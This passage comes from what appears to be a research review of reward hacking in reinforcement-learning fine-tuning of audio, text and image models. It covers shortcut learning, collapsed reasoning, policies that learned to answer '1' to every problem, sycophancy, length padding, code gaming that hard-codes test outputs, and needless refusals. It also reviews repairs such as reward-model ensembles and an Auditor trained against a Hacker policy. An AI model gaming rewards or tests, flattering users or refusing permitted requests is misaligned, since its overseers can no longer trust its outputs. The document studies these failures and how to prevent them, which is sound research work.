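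This may be because GRPO compares answers within a group. If a model can reach the right option by either reading the text or listening to the recording, both approaches earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour listening. When the text doesn't help, answers based on the recording are correct more often, and training reinforces them.

But the filter also removed easy questions. When every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group, so harder questions might have helped even if their difficulty had nothing to do with sound. Ruling this out would require running GRPO on equally difficult questions that can be answered from the text alone.

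The model in the last row has the best MMAU score, although it was fine-tuned only on questions that models could answer without the audio. He et al. attribute this to the similarity between the training questions and MMAU, where models can also answer about half the questions without audio. A model can therefore climb the MMAU ranking partly by getting better at questions that do not test its hearing.

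### Training an audio model on text

In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) asked how much of GRPO's benefit depends on sound. The reward was 1 if the response contained the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The models gave an option without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers trained three versions each of Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, an older, weaker model. They trained the first version on AVQA, a set of human-written questions about everyday videos, with the soundtrack as input. They trained the second on the same questions without the soundtrack, and the third on ARC-Easy, a set of text-only science questions. They then tested every version on MMAU with and without the audio.

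| Model | GRPO training | With audio | Without audio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 52.7% | 30.5% | 22.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA with audio | 63.2% | 44.6% | 18.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA, text only | 58.8% | 42.4% | 16.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | ARC-Easy, text only | 60.2% | 42.2% | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 65.9% | 49.3% | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA with audio | 68.6% | 51.7% | 16.9 |
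| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA, text only | 65.6% | 49.2% | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | ARC-Easy, text only | 68.2% | 51.7% | 16.5 |

Training Qwen2-Audio on recordings with GRPO raised its accuracy by 10.5 points with audio and by 14.1 points without it, so the recording added less to its score after training than before. This comparison is a little unfair, because a model that does better without audio has fewer missed questions for the recording to help with. As a share of the questions missed without audio, the recording's net benefit rose slightly, from 32% to 34% for Qwen2-Audio and from 33% to 35% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On either measure, GRPO did little to improve the models' use of sound.

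He and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced the audio with silence. One of their five models was R1-AQA, which Li and colleagues made by applying GRPO to Qwen2-Audio, also with AVQA. With silence, R1-AQA scored 50.0% on MMAU and Qwen2-Audio scored 38.8%. That 38.8% is higher than the 30.5% starting score that Rouditchenko and colleagues measured, perhaps because Rouditchenko's team removed the audio instead of silencing it and the two teams used different versions of the benchmark.

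The most surprising result is that training on ARC-Easy's written science questions brought Qwen2.5-Omni to 68.2% accuracy, almost the 68.6% it reached by training on audio. The difference is four questions in a thousand, which is too few to rank the two methods. The gain over the untrained model is only 23 questions, and with one score per setting, part of it could be chance. Qwen2-Audio gained 7.5 points from the same science questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

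### Shortcuts or better reasoning?

Rouditchenko and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improved the models' text-based reasoning. Since the models wrote out no reasoning, this must mean they got better at choosing an option using information learned before GRPO. A less favorable possibility is shortcut learning, in which the models learned patterns in how people word questions and options that happened to hold in MMAU too.

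The ARC-Easy results favour better reasoning over learned shortcuts as the explanation for the gains from text training. ARC-Easy's science questions cannot teach a model how AVQA's options are phrased, yet they helped Qwen2-Audio slightly more than AVQA's own text did. Qwen2.5-Omni gained nothing from AVQA's text, where AVQA's shortcuts should have been easiest to learn. However, some shortcuts may work on many multiple-choice tests, such as choosing the most specific option. The drop that He and colleagues found on audio-dependent questions after GRPO with mixed data also looks more like the result of a shortcut than of better reasoning.

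Part of the rise in Qwen2-Audio's score without audio may also come from the model learning to pick an option even when it has no recording. Before training, it may have answered some questions by saying it could not hear anything, which the scoring would count as wrong. Rouditchenko and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but the starting score of 30.5%, barely above chance, is consistent with it.

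A better test would pair each question and its options with several recordings, chosen so that every option is correct equally often. A model relying on the wording alone would then average 25%, and one that had learned only shortcuts would show no gain from training. If training on ARC-Easy still raised accuracy on such questions, it must have helped the model reason about what it heard. The eight versions in the table would be good candidates for this test. Counting refusals in the runs without audio would test the simpler explanation that refusals affected those scores.

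### When the reasoning gets shorter

Many developers reward audio models for writing out their reasoning first, hoping to improve the answer, but early results were discouraging. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio with GRPO, it scored 64.5% on MMAU if it answered directly and 61.1% if it had to reason explicitly.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report*, argue that audio models reason about the wrong thing. Asked why a song is sad, a model may point to sad lyrics when it should point to the minor key and falling melody. The researchers, at the Chinese company StepFun, had their model generate several chains of reasoning for each question, then trained it on those that mentioned acoustic features and reached the right answer. They then applied PPO, with no KL penalty. For audio questions, the reward was 0.8 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for including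 any reasoning.

In a run without the 0.2 bonus, the reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 after 60 iterations. With the bonus, it stayed between 2,300 and 2,800 tokens. Accuracy on MMAU was 76.5% without the bonus and 77.7% with it. Tian and colleagues call the shrinkage a collapse and interpret the accuracy gap as evidence that the longer reasoning contains real acoustic analysis.

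The shorter reasoning hardly counts as reward hacking, because nothing in this reward favored brevity. The team also reports that the two runs reached similar average rewards. If users only want the answer, losing about one point of accuracy to halve the reasoning is an efficient trade. Even that loss is uncertain, since it would amount to 12 questions on the 1,000-question version of MMAU. If users also want to check how the model reached its answer, shorter reasoning is a real loss that the reward didn't account for.

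Adding the bonus makes the reward easier to hack, because any reasoning would earn it, even a single empty sentence. It is therefore unclear why the bonus kept the reasoning long. Perhaps, without it, a growing share of responses skipped the reasoning altogether, which lowered the average length. Reasoning length also depended on the training questions. It fell to 1,800–2,000 tokens in a run on questions that the model had failed in all eight earlier attempts.

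The length of a model's reasoning is poor evidence that it listened. The filter checked that the reasoning mentioned acoustic features, which a model can do without describing them correctly. In one published example, the reasoning about a song includes a stage direction in which the model taps its foot to find the tempo. Running the silent-audio test on the reasoning itself would be more convincing. If the model still wrote about minor keys and breathy vocals when it received silence, the extra tokens would not be based on the audio.

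### Human feedback as the remedy

About five months later, the same company raised a different complaint about answer-only rewards. In *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that models trained this way for a long time become more accurate on tests but worse to talk to, with terse, mechanical and emotionally flat replies. They call this the "verifiable reward trap". The rewards depend only on what a reply says, so they don't encourage the model to preserve tone or the flow of a conversation.

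This would be a case of a reward that omits something people value, like the recogniser score that produced a monotone Korean voice. The argument is plausible, but the report gives no measurements of the decline, such as a comparison of the length or tone of replies before and after training with an answer-only reward.

The proposed remedy is RLHF with a reward model trained on people's judgements of whole interactions. The reward model compares the policy's reply with a reference reply to the same conversation, using written criteria where they exist and a general preference otherwise. PPO then optimises the policy using the resulting reward and a KL penalty.

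The evidence consists of eight benchmarks on which models listen to speech or other audio and reply in text.

| Benchmark | Step-Audio-R1 | Step-Audio-R1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio MultiChallenge (long spoken conversations) | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| Questions about the speaker's own voice (87 samples) | 64.4 | 82.8 |
| MMAU | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Spoken mathematics | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| Average of all eight | 72.5 | 78.0 |

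The new model improved a lot in long conversations, and its performance on questions with a known answer barely dropped. But these tests measure whether a model remembers earlier turns, follows instructions and stays consistent. They don't include human ratings of whether the model is pleasant to talk to, and text replies cannot show whether a voice sounds natural. The new model also had extra training on audio reasoning and multi-turn conversation before RLHF. The gains could have come from that training or from RLHF, since there was no version that skipped RLHF to compare against.

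The Step-Audio-R1.5 report does not describe any check for whether the model learned to hack its new reward model. Such a check would have people rate replies from several points in training, to see whether their ratings kept rising with the reward model's score. Padding would be the first thing to look for, since the training aimed to make replies less terse. The KL penalty offers some protection, but the report does not give its weight. Of these models, Step-Audio-R1.5 comes closest to RLHF as chatbot developers use it, but it has the least evidence on whether it exploits its reward.

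### Rewards for listening

Several teams have tried instead to design rewards that a model can earn only by using the sound. In *Audio-R1*, Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues (2026) built puzzles from unlabelled recordings. The model has to identify copies of a given clip, choose the segment that fills a gap, or put three shuffled segments back in order. The correct answer is known from how each puzzle was built, and the text gives no clue to it. After GRPO on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-Omni's average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks rose by 4.0 points, from 62.2% to 66.2%, across three training runs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same puzzles added 1.5 points.

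These puzzles require the recording, but the model can often solve them using only the spoken words. The instructions for the ordering task include transcribing each segment and looking for questions followed by answers. Written science questions also seem to have raised the same model's score on MMAU, so higher benchmark accuracy does not establish better listening. The paper's main results do not include the silent-audio test, which would show how much of the gain disappears when the sound is removed.

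*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. A recent copy of the model hears the recording and compares pairs of reasoning chains, and chains that win more often get a higher reward. Every 200 steps, the improved model takes over as judge if its accuracy has not dropped. Compared with a model trained on the same data with rewards only for correct answers and format, the AudioRSI model scored higher on MMSU's reasoning questions (80.5% against 78.1%) but lower on its perception questions (45.6% against 47.1%). Each model was trained only once, so the lower perception score could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement one would expect from a reward for listening. A judge that prefers explicit, well-organised reasoning may simply teach the model to write that way.

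*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stronger outside model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge. The judge listens to each recording and writes criteria for good reasoning about it. During training, the judge drops criteria that all or none of the trained model's answers meet and adds new ones aimed at that model's current weaknesses. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, so the researchers expected the model to pad its reasoning and added a penalty that grows with length. Their model reached 52.8% on MMSU's perception questions, 4.3 points above the best earlier model of similar size.

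This is the best sign so far that a reward can improve listening, because those questions are relatively hard to answer from the text alone. The five models that He and colleagues tested averaged 31.2% on them when given silence, compared with 25% for guessing. But R1-AQA scored 42.0%, so a model can apparently still do well above chance without the recording. The result also depends on the judge using the sound, and Park and colleagues found that audio judges often don't. Gemini 3.1 Pro itself scores 81.1% on the same questions, so it probably detects much of what the smaller model misses, and some of the improvement may come from having such a capable teacher.

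## Experiments that vary the labels or the optimisation separately

Researchers could test whether biased labels or strong optimisation causes reward hacking by training four policies, one for each combination of balanced or biased labels with weak or strong optimisation. A limited search found no RLHF study with this design in text or audio. The closest studies vary the training data, the starting policy, the reward or the strength of optimisation, and all use automatic rewards instead of human preferences.

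### The missing experiment

For a text version, researchers could draw two equally large sets from a large pool of human comparisons between chatbot answers. The longer answer would win half the time in one set and 65% of the time in the other. They would fit a reward model to each set and optimise the same base policy against each reward model, stopping once at a small KL divergence and once at a large one. Raters who did not know which policy wrote each answer would then judge its quality. A speech version would use listeners' choices between clips and vary how often the slower clip wins.

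A reward model can still be biased after its labels are balanced, so researchers would need to check the model as well. One of Singhal and colleagues' reward models still favoured longer answers after they had balanced its data for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another. Features that tend to occur together can explain the same choices equally well but lead to different policies. Raters should therefore judge overall quality, not only the feature that the researchers balanced.

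Researchers would also need to measure optimisation strength by recording how far each policy moved from the base policy. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this distance, measured as KL divergence, varies with the training method.

The table shows the share of answers with an unwanted feature under three possible results. The first column follows from the covariance result for sycophancy when raters choose the feature in 62% of mixed pairs and $\eta$ is 1 or 5. The other two columns are invented.

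| | Optimisation amplifies a label bias | Optimisation alone does harm | Each does separate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels, weak optimisation | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Balanced labels, strong optimisation | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Skewed labels, weak optimisation | 41% | 35% | 45% |
| Skewed labels, strong optimisation | 83% | 60% | 70% |
| Main effect of labels (points) | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Main effect of optimisation (points) | 21 | 25 | 25 |
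| Interaction (points) | 42 | 0 | 0 |

The main effect of labels is the change from replacing balanced labels with skewed ones, averaged over both optimisation strengths. The main effect of optimisation is the change from replacing weaker optimisation with stronger, averaged over both sets of labels. The interaction is how much more damage stronger optimisation does with skewed labels than with balanced ones.

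Optimisation can have a main effect even when it is not harmful by itself. In the first column, the main effect is 21 points, although strong optimisation has no effect when the labels are balanced. The most informative policy is the one with balanced labels and strong optimisation. The gold-reward experiments suggest that its quality would fall, but they did not include a condition with skewed labels for comparison.

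Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that rater bias has a stronger effect under a weaker KL penalty, and say that nobody has yet measured the size of this interaction in real RLHF systems. Measuring it would take a lot of ratings. With 400 yes-or-no judgements per policy, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for a main effect and about 5 for the interaction. Each combination of rater bias and KL penalty would also need several training runs, since runs with identical settings can end differently.

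### Changing the mix of training examples

In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to classify long documents and explain its decisions. After fine-tuning it, they applied GRPO with a verifiable reward of 1 for the right class and −1 for a wrong one. In one task, the model read hospital discharge summaries and predicted whether the patient would be readmitted, as 22% of patients were.

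When every batch contained a balanced mix of patients who were readmitted and patients who were not, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the model's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each class equally, from 0.620 to 0.652. Without balanced batches, GRPO lowered macro-F1 from 0.620 to 0.586, and the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients.

The reward helps explain this collapse, because predicting the majority class is the best way to get reward when the text gives little help. A policy that learned nothing from the summaries would be right 78% of the time if it always predicted no readmission, and its average reward would be 0.56. If it instead predicted readmission for a random 22% of patients, it would be right 66% of the time and its average reward would be 0.31.

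Class imbalance alone was not enough to cause the collapse. In a dataset of legal contracts, the rarest class made up only 11% of examples, yet macro-F1 was slightly higher without balancing (0.857 against 0.851). On a dataset of peer reviews, balancing made almost no difference. Readmission is much harder to predict than the labels in either dataset, which may be why the model collapsed to guessing the majority class only there. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the strength of optimisation, so it is unclear whether a stronger KL penalty or a shorter run would have prevented the collapse.

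The collapsed model also scored higher on an automatic check of whether the evidence supported its explanations (0.080 against 0.057). Its predictions were mostly negative, and those were easier to support.

The closest audio study balanced its training data by type of sound, not by answer. In *Data-Balanced Curriculum Learning for Audio Question Answering*, Wijngaard, Formisano and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio on multiple-choice questions, with a verifiable reward for the correct answer and format. A small language model sorted the questions into 24 sound categories, and the researchers filtered out the most common ones, mainly human sounds and mixed environmental sounds.

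Accuracy on the DCASE 2025 challenge test set was 63.1% after fine-tuning and GRPO without the filter, and 64.2% with it. Fine-tuning alone reached about 64%, so the filter did little more than recover what GRPO had lost. The 1.1-point gain could also be chance, since a single score on a test of 2,000 questions would have a standard error of about one point. The 11.7-point gap in the abstract is with Gemini 2.0 Flash, not with the same model trained without balancing.

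Wijngaard and colleagues did not hold optimisation fixed, because filtering reduced the amount of data and their configurations differed in the number of training stages and passes. The paper describes the filter's threshold in two incompatible ways, as a multiple of the average category size and as a number of standard deviations above it, so it is hard to tell how much data the filter removed.

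A separate experiment with a curriculum that starts with easy questions also reached 64.2%. But the language model that rated the difficulty saw only the text, so some of the "easy" questions may have been answerable without listening. Neither change balanced the wording or position of the correct answers, and that kind of skew would let a model ignore the sound.

### Changing the starting policy

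A policy can also collapse when the reward treats every good answer equally. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) ran GRPO on a tiny policy that chooses among 20 answers, three of them correct. Each correct answer earned the same verifiable reward, and there was no KL penalty. They tried three starting ratios among the correct answers (1:1:1, 1.5:1.2:1 and 4:2:1), with five random seeds each.

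In every run, the policy ended up heavily favouring one correct answer. From the even start, it favoured the first answer in three runs and each of the other two in one run. In all five runs from each uneven start, it favoured the answer that began ahead. Judging by the final spread of probabilities, the favoured answer held roughly 90% of the total probability of correct answers after the mildly uneven start and roughly 96% after the strongly uneven one.

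GRPO gives each correct sample the same advantage $A^+$, but an answer that the policy samples more often contributes more to each update. For two correct answers with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the expected change in one step is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right] = \alpha\, A^+ K\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

where $K$ is the number of samples and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The answer that is ahead therefore pulls further ahead. From an even start, the expected change is zero, but chance soon gives one answer more samples than the others. The losers then have little opportunity to recover, because an answer with a probability of 1% appears in a group of eight samples only 8% of the time.

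The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as in the base policy, so it inherits any skew the base policy has between them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* argues that replacing KL with another divergence would not remove this skew. Without a KL penalty, GRPO can amplify it.

This collapse is a loss of diversity, not reward hacking, because the policy kept giving correct answers. The skew was in the starting policy, not the labels. But the experiment shows that balanced rewards don't guarantee a balanced policy, and that a single run from an even start could wrongly suggest that the reward had favoured the answer the policy collapsed to.

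The starting policy also made a difference in a much larger study of content moderation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with no KL penalty to train models at Meta to decide whether content broke a policy and to explain why. When the reward depended on whether the final verdict matched the correct label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some responses gave only the verdict. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but largely because shorter explanations contained fewer statements to check.

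Models that started reinforcement learning without first learning from worked examples increasingly failed to follow instructions. Models that had first learned from worked examples kept the right format but more often invented plausible reasons for the correct verdict. Both groups had the same type of reward, so the starting policy probably influenced which fault appeared.

Liu and colleagues call the shrinking explanations reward hacking. As with the shortened reasoning of Step-Audio-R1, the term fits only if people need the explanations. Some evidence suggests that the explanations also helped the model decide. Adding rewards for staying within a target length and for reasoning quality raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.60 in one model and from 0.49 to 0.61 in another. In the second model, the length reward had no effect by itself.

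The researchers report that accuracy was consistently better without a KL penalty, but they do not say how long the explanations were with the penalty. A penalty might have preserved the explanations, with somewhat lower accuracy.

### When the policy supplies its own labels

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating labels from optimisation in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They studied GRPO on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem eight times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. Each response earns one point for matching that answer and another for using the right format, so the maximum reward is 2.

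Under this reward, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, a clear case of reward hacking. The same model stayed stable when the researchers rewarded it for matching the true answers.

Suppose five of the eight samples answer "1". After GRPO standardises the rewards, each of those five has an advantage of 0.77 and each of the others −1.29, whether or not "1" is correct. Part of the model's tendency to write "1" comes from parameters that it uses for every problem, so the update also makes "1" more likely on other problems, where it then wins more votes. Once all eight samples agree, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. Ye and colleagues prove that this state is stable in a simplified model where the KL penalty is not too strong.

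Another set of runs varied how strongly the reward acted on the tokens of the final answer, while keeping its full effect on the reasoning. These runs used a softer reward, based on each answer's share of a pool that included the model's votes and some extra comparisons. Training was stable when the weight on the answer tokens was 0 or 0.25. At 0.5, accuracy gradually declined, and at 0.75 it quickly collapsed.

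Together, these runs fill three of the four cells of a crossed design:

| Source of the labels | Little or no pressure on answer tokens | Full pressure on answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Not tested | Stable |
| The model's own answers | Stable | Collapse |

If the missing cell would also be stable, this is an interaction, because neither the unreliable labels nor the full optimisation pressure caused a collapse alone. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers usually collect a batch of labels before they optimise. In this experiment, each update changed the votes that served as labels for the next update, so stronger optimisation also made the labels worse.

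Reducing the optimisation pressure on a few tokens is different from lowering $\eta$ for the whole output. Total KL divergence stayed low even as the model collapsed, because the final answer was such a small part of the text. Judged only by total KL divergence, the optimisation would have seemed weak.

This failure can also occur without self-made labels. When Ye and colleagues replaced the votes with scores from separate reward models that judge reasoning, the same small model collapsed within about 40 steps. A stronger starting model reduced the damage. With majority voting, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, which resembles the rise and fall in the gold-reward experiments.

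### Crossing several factors at once

The closest factorial experiment uses images rather than audio. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images and refuse unsafe requests. They crossed reward design with data ambiguity and model size, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. They used GRPO with a KL weight of 0.04 throughout this part of the study.

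All the rewards were automatic. An outcome-only reward depended mainly on whether the model answered or refused. An answer-aware reward also depended on how many words the response shared with a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model was used in place of human raters to classify each response as hacking or not. Hacking included needless refusals and generic answers that ignored the image.

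| Model size | Reward | Hacking rate, clear cases only | Hacking rate, ambiguous cases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Outcome-only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 2 billion | Answer-aware | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion | Outcome-only | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| 4 billion | Answer-aware | 16.6% | 19.9% |

In the 2-billion-parameter model, the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate by about 17 points with either kind of data, and ambiguous data raised it by about 5 points with either reward. The interaction was only 0.4 points. Reward design interacted more clearly with model size. On clear cases, the advantage of the answer-aware reward shrank from 17 points in the smallest model to about 5 at 8 billion parameters and 6 at 32 billion.

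The table makes the effect of ambiguity look more certain than it is. The ambiguous condition had its own training and test sets, and 182 of its 512 test questions were ambiguous. If the smallest model behaved as before on clear questions and hacked on 58% of the ambiguous ones, its overall rate would rise from 42.6% to 48.1%. The increase could therefore come entirely from harder test questions rather than from the training data.

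Under the outcome-only reward, the mix of labels can make a shortcut score well. The reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it, and −1.5 for refusing a harmless request and 1.5 for answering it. It also deducted 0.01 points per word. If an answer is 100 words longer than a refusal, a policy that cannot distinguish the two kinds of request scores higher by refusing everything when over 22% of requests are risky, and by answering everything when fewer are. In the training set without ambiguous cases, 36% were risky.

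Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning created new failures as well as preserving old ones. They cite the newly rewarded failure rate, the hacking rate among responses that the training reward scored above the fine-tuned model's response to the same request. In several settings it was higher than the overall hacking rate. This shows that the reward was flawed, but not that the failures were new, because the fine-tuned model's response might also have been a hack that scored lower. Direct comparisons of responses before and after training are better evidence. The judge rated the smallest model's responses 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale after training with the outcome-only reward, although the training reward had risen. With the answer-aware reward, ratings rose slightly on average at every model size, but between 26% and 42% of responses still got worse.

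Adding a check for visual evidence had mixed results. When the reward counted words that matched a list of objects in the image, hacking rose by 2 to 3 points at every model size. When a large model judged whether the response fitted the image, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, but the second test used questions about charts, so the task changed as well.

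A separate test compared algorithms using a deliberately extreme reward of 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and at most 1 point for anything else. The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a different clipping rule, the rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% at 8 billion parameters.

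This difference may come from optimisation strength. If one sample in eight hits the phrase and the others score −1, that sample's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. With the same KL weight, RLOO therefore reinforces that sample more than twice as strongly. RLOO also reached a high reward soonest in the smallest model, and GRPO was slowest. Comparing the algorithms at equal KL divergence would show whether GRPO is safer or just slower to exploit the reward.

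The table sets out what each of these studies can separate.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Balance of classes in each batch | Reward and starting model | Skewed data led to collapse on one of three datasets |
| Wijngaard and colleagues | Balance of sound categories, and with it the amount of data | Base model and type of reward | Little about skewed answers or optimisation strength |
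| Lochab and colleagues | Starting probabilities | Reward and algorithm | Diversity can collapse from an even start, and a skewed start decides the winner |
| Liu and colleagues | Parts of the reward, and fine-tuning beforehand | Algorithm, with no KL penalty | Explanations can shrink when the reward ignores them |
| Ye and colleagues | Source of the labels and, separately, pressure on answer tokens | Training problems and KL weight | Unreliable labels and strong pressure caused collapse together |
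| Yao and colleagues | Reward, ambiguity and model size, with algorithms tested separately | KL weight | Reward design mattered most in small models |

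## What repairs reveal about the cause

A repair for reward hacking can also serve as an experiment on its cause. If changing one part of training removes a hack, that part was needed for the hack in that setting, though it may not have been enough on its own. This inference is limited because a repair can counteract a fault that came from somewhere else, and many repairs also weaken optimisation. Researchers tested the repairs below on text models, mostly with rewards learned from preferences.

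### Changing the labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models overrate jargon, vagueness and length, and tried to correct this bias with new training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these counterfactual pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

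| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average miscalibration, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with people, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement grew for sycophancy and structure because training against these features overcorrected. The original reward models had not favoured them more than people did.

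The experiment shows that new preference data can change what a reward model rewards, but not that the original labels caused the bias. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in losing answers, so training on them lowers the model's score for the feature, whatever had raised it before. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether a policy's answers would have improved.

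*Reward Bias Substitution* collects other researchers' results from training policies after balancing preference data for length. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a simulated judge preferred the policy trained on balanced data to the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons for Stack Exchange but only 44% for RLCD. When a later team balanced WebGPT, the policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after it. GPT-4o judged the new policy worse in 45% of comparisons and better in 25%. The long answers in that case probably depended on skewed labels, but removing the skew seems to have discarded information about quality too.

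### Changing what the reward model learns

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, keep the labels and change how the reward model learns from them. Their method, PRISM, aims for invariance, meaning that adding length or flattery to an answer should not change its score. For a pair of answers, the training loss is roughly

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

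$K$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting it gives pairs that a shortcut cannot separate more influence on training. The second term penalizes the reward model for tracking a shortcut feature, where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward and feature $j$ across a batch of answers. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, the first change alters a pair's influence by at most about 10%, so the correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the effect.

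PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best earlier method built on Llama 3 8B. On RM-Bench, a harder test, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But on the benchmark's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, PRISM chose correctly only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A correlation near zero therefore does not mean that style no longer misleads the reward model.

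The list of features includes creativity and helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o. Penalising a correlation with helpfulness risks removing something the reward is supposed to measure.

### Combining several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests a repair for errors that arise by chance in training. The researchers trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

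Suppose four of the models give a bad answer a score of about 1 and the fifth gives it 4. Its mean score is 1.6, which beats a good answer that all five score at 1.5. The bad answer loses under two more conservative rules. Taking the lowest score gives it about 1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it about 0.9.

A gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers flipped a random quarter of them to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-N, both conservative rules prevented any decline in the gold score up to 12,500 samples, with or without the flipped labels. The final gold score was higher than with a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. Taking the mean did not prevent the decline with noisy labels. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty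 to eliminate it.

Because the five models learned from the same labels, their disagreements came from the randomness of training. The success of the conservative rules therefore suggests that the decline required errors specific to one reward model. An ensemble does not protect against a bias that all its members have learned. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that in a separate study of ensembles, the policy still wrote longer summaries.

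### Training a detector against a hacker

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a classifier, called the Auditor, to recognise answers that exploit the reward model. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of its score. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection.

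The Auditor's examples of genuine quality are preferred answers from the preference data. Its examples of exploitation are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way. The researchers measure how unusual this difference is by finding the direction in activation space from the rejected answer to the preferred one and checking how far the Hacker's answer departs from it.

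In the second stage, a new policy trains with PPO on the reward

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\, A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer keeps 79% of its reward at $A = 0.89$ and only 4% at $A = 0.21$. Those were the Auditor's average estimates for 500 genuine answers and 500 exploitative ones, which the reward model scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89.

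The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tested sycophancy, length and code gaming separately. "Code gaming" means passing visible tests by tricks such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
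| PPO with a stronger focus on KL | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO with an averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor removed nearly all of the added sycophancy while preserving the gain in helpfulness. It uses the activations of the same reward model that the policy was exploiting, so those activations must have contained information about exploitation that the model's score left out. Most of the hacking therefore depended on the faulty score, and fixing it did not require replacing PPO. But the Auditor also relied on information beyond the preference labels, because the researchers checked its genuine examples against separate measures of quality. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures caused by the preference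 data itself.

The averaged ensemble removed only about half of the added sycophancy. This may be because all its reward models share a bias learned from the human choices in HH-RLHF. It may also be because the ensemble used the mean, which was the weakest rule in the earlier experiments.

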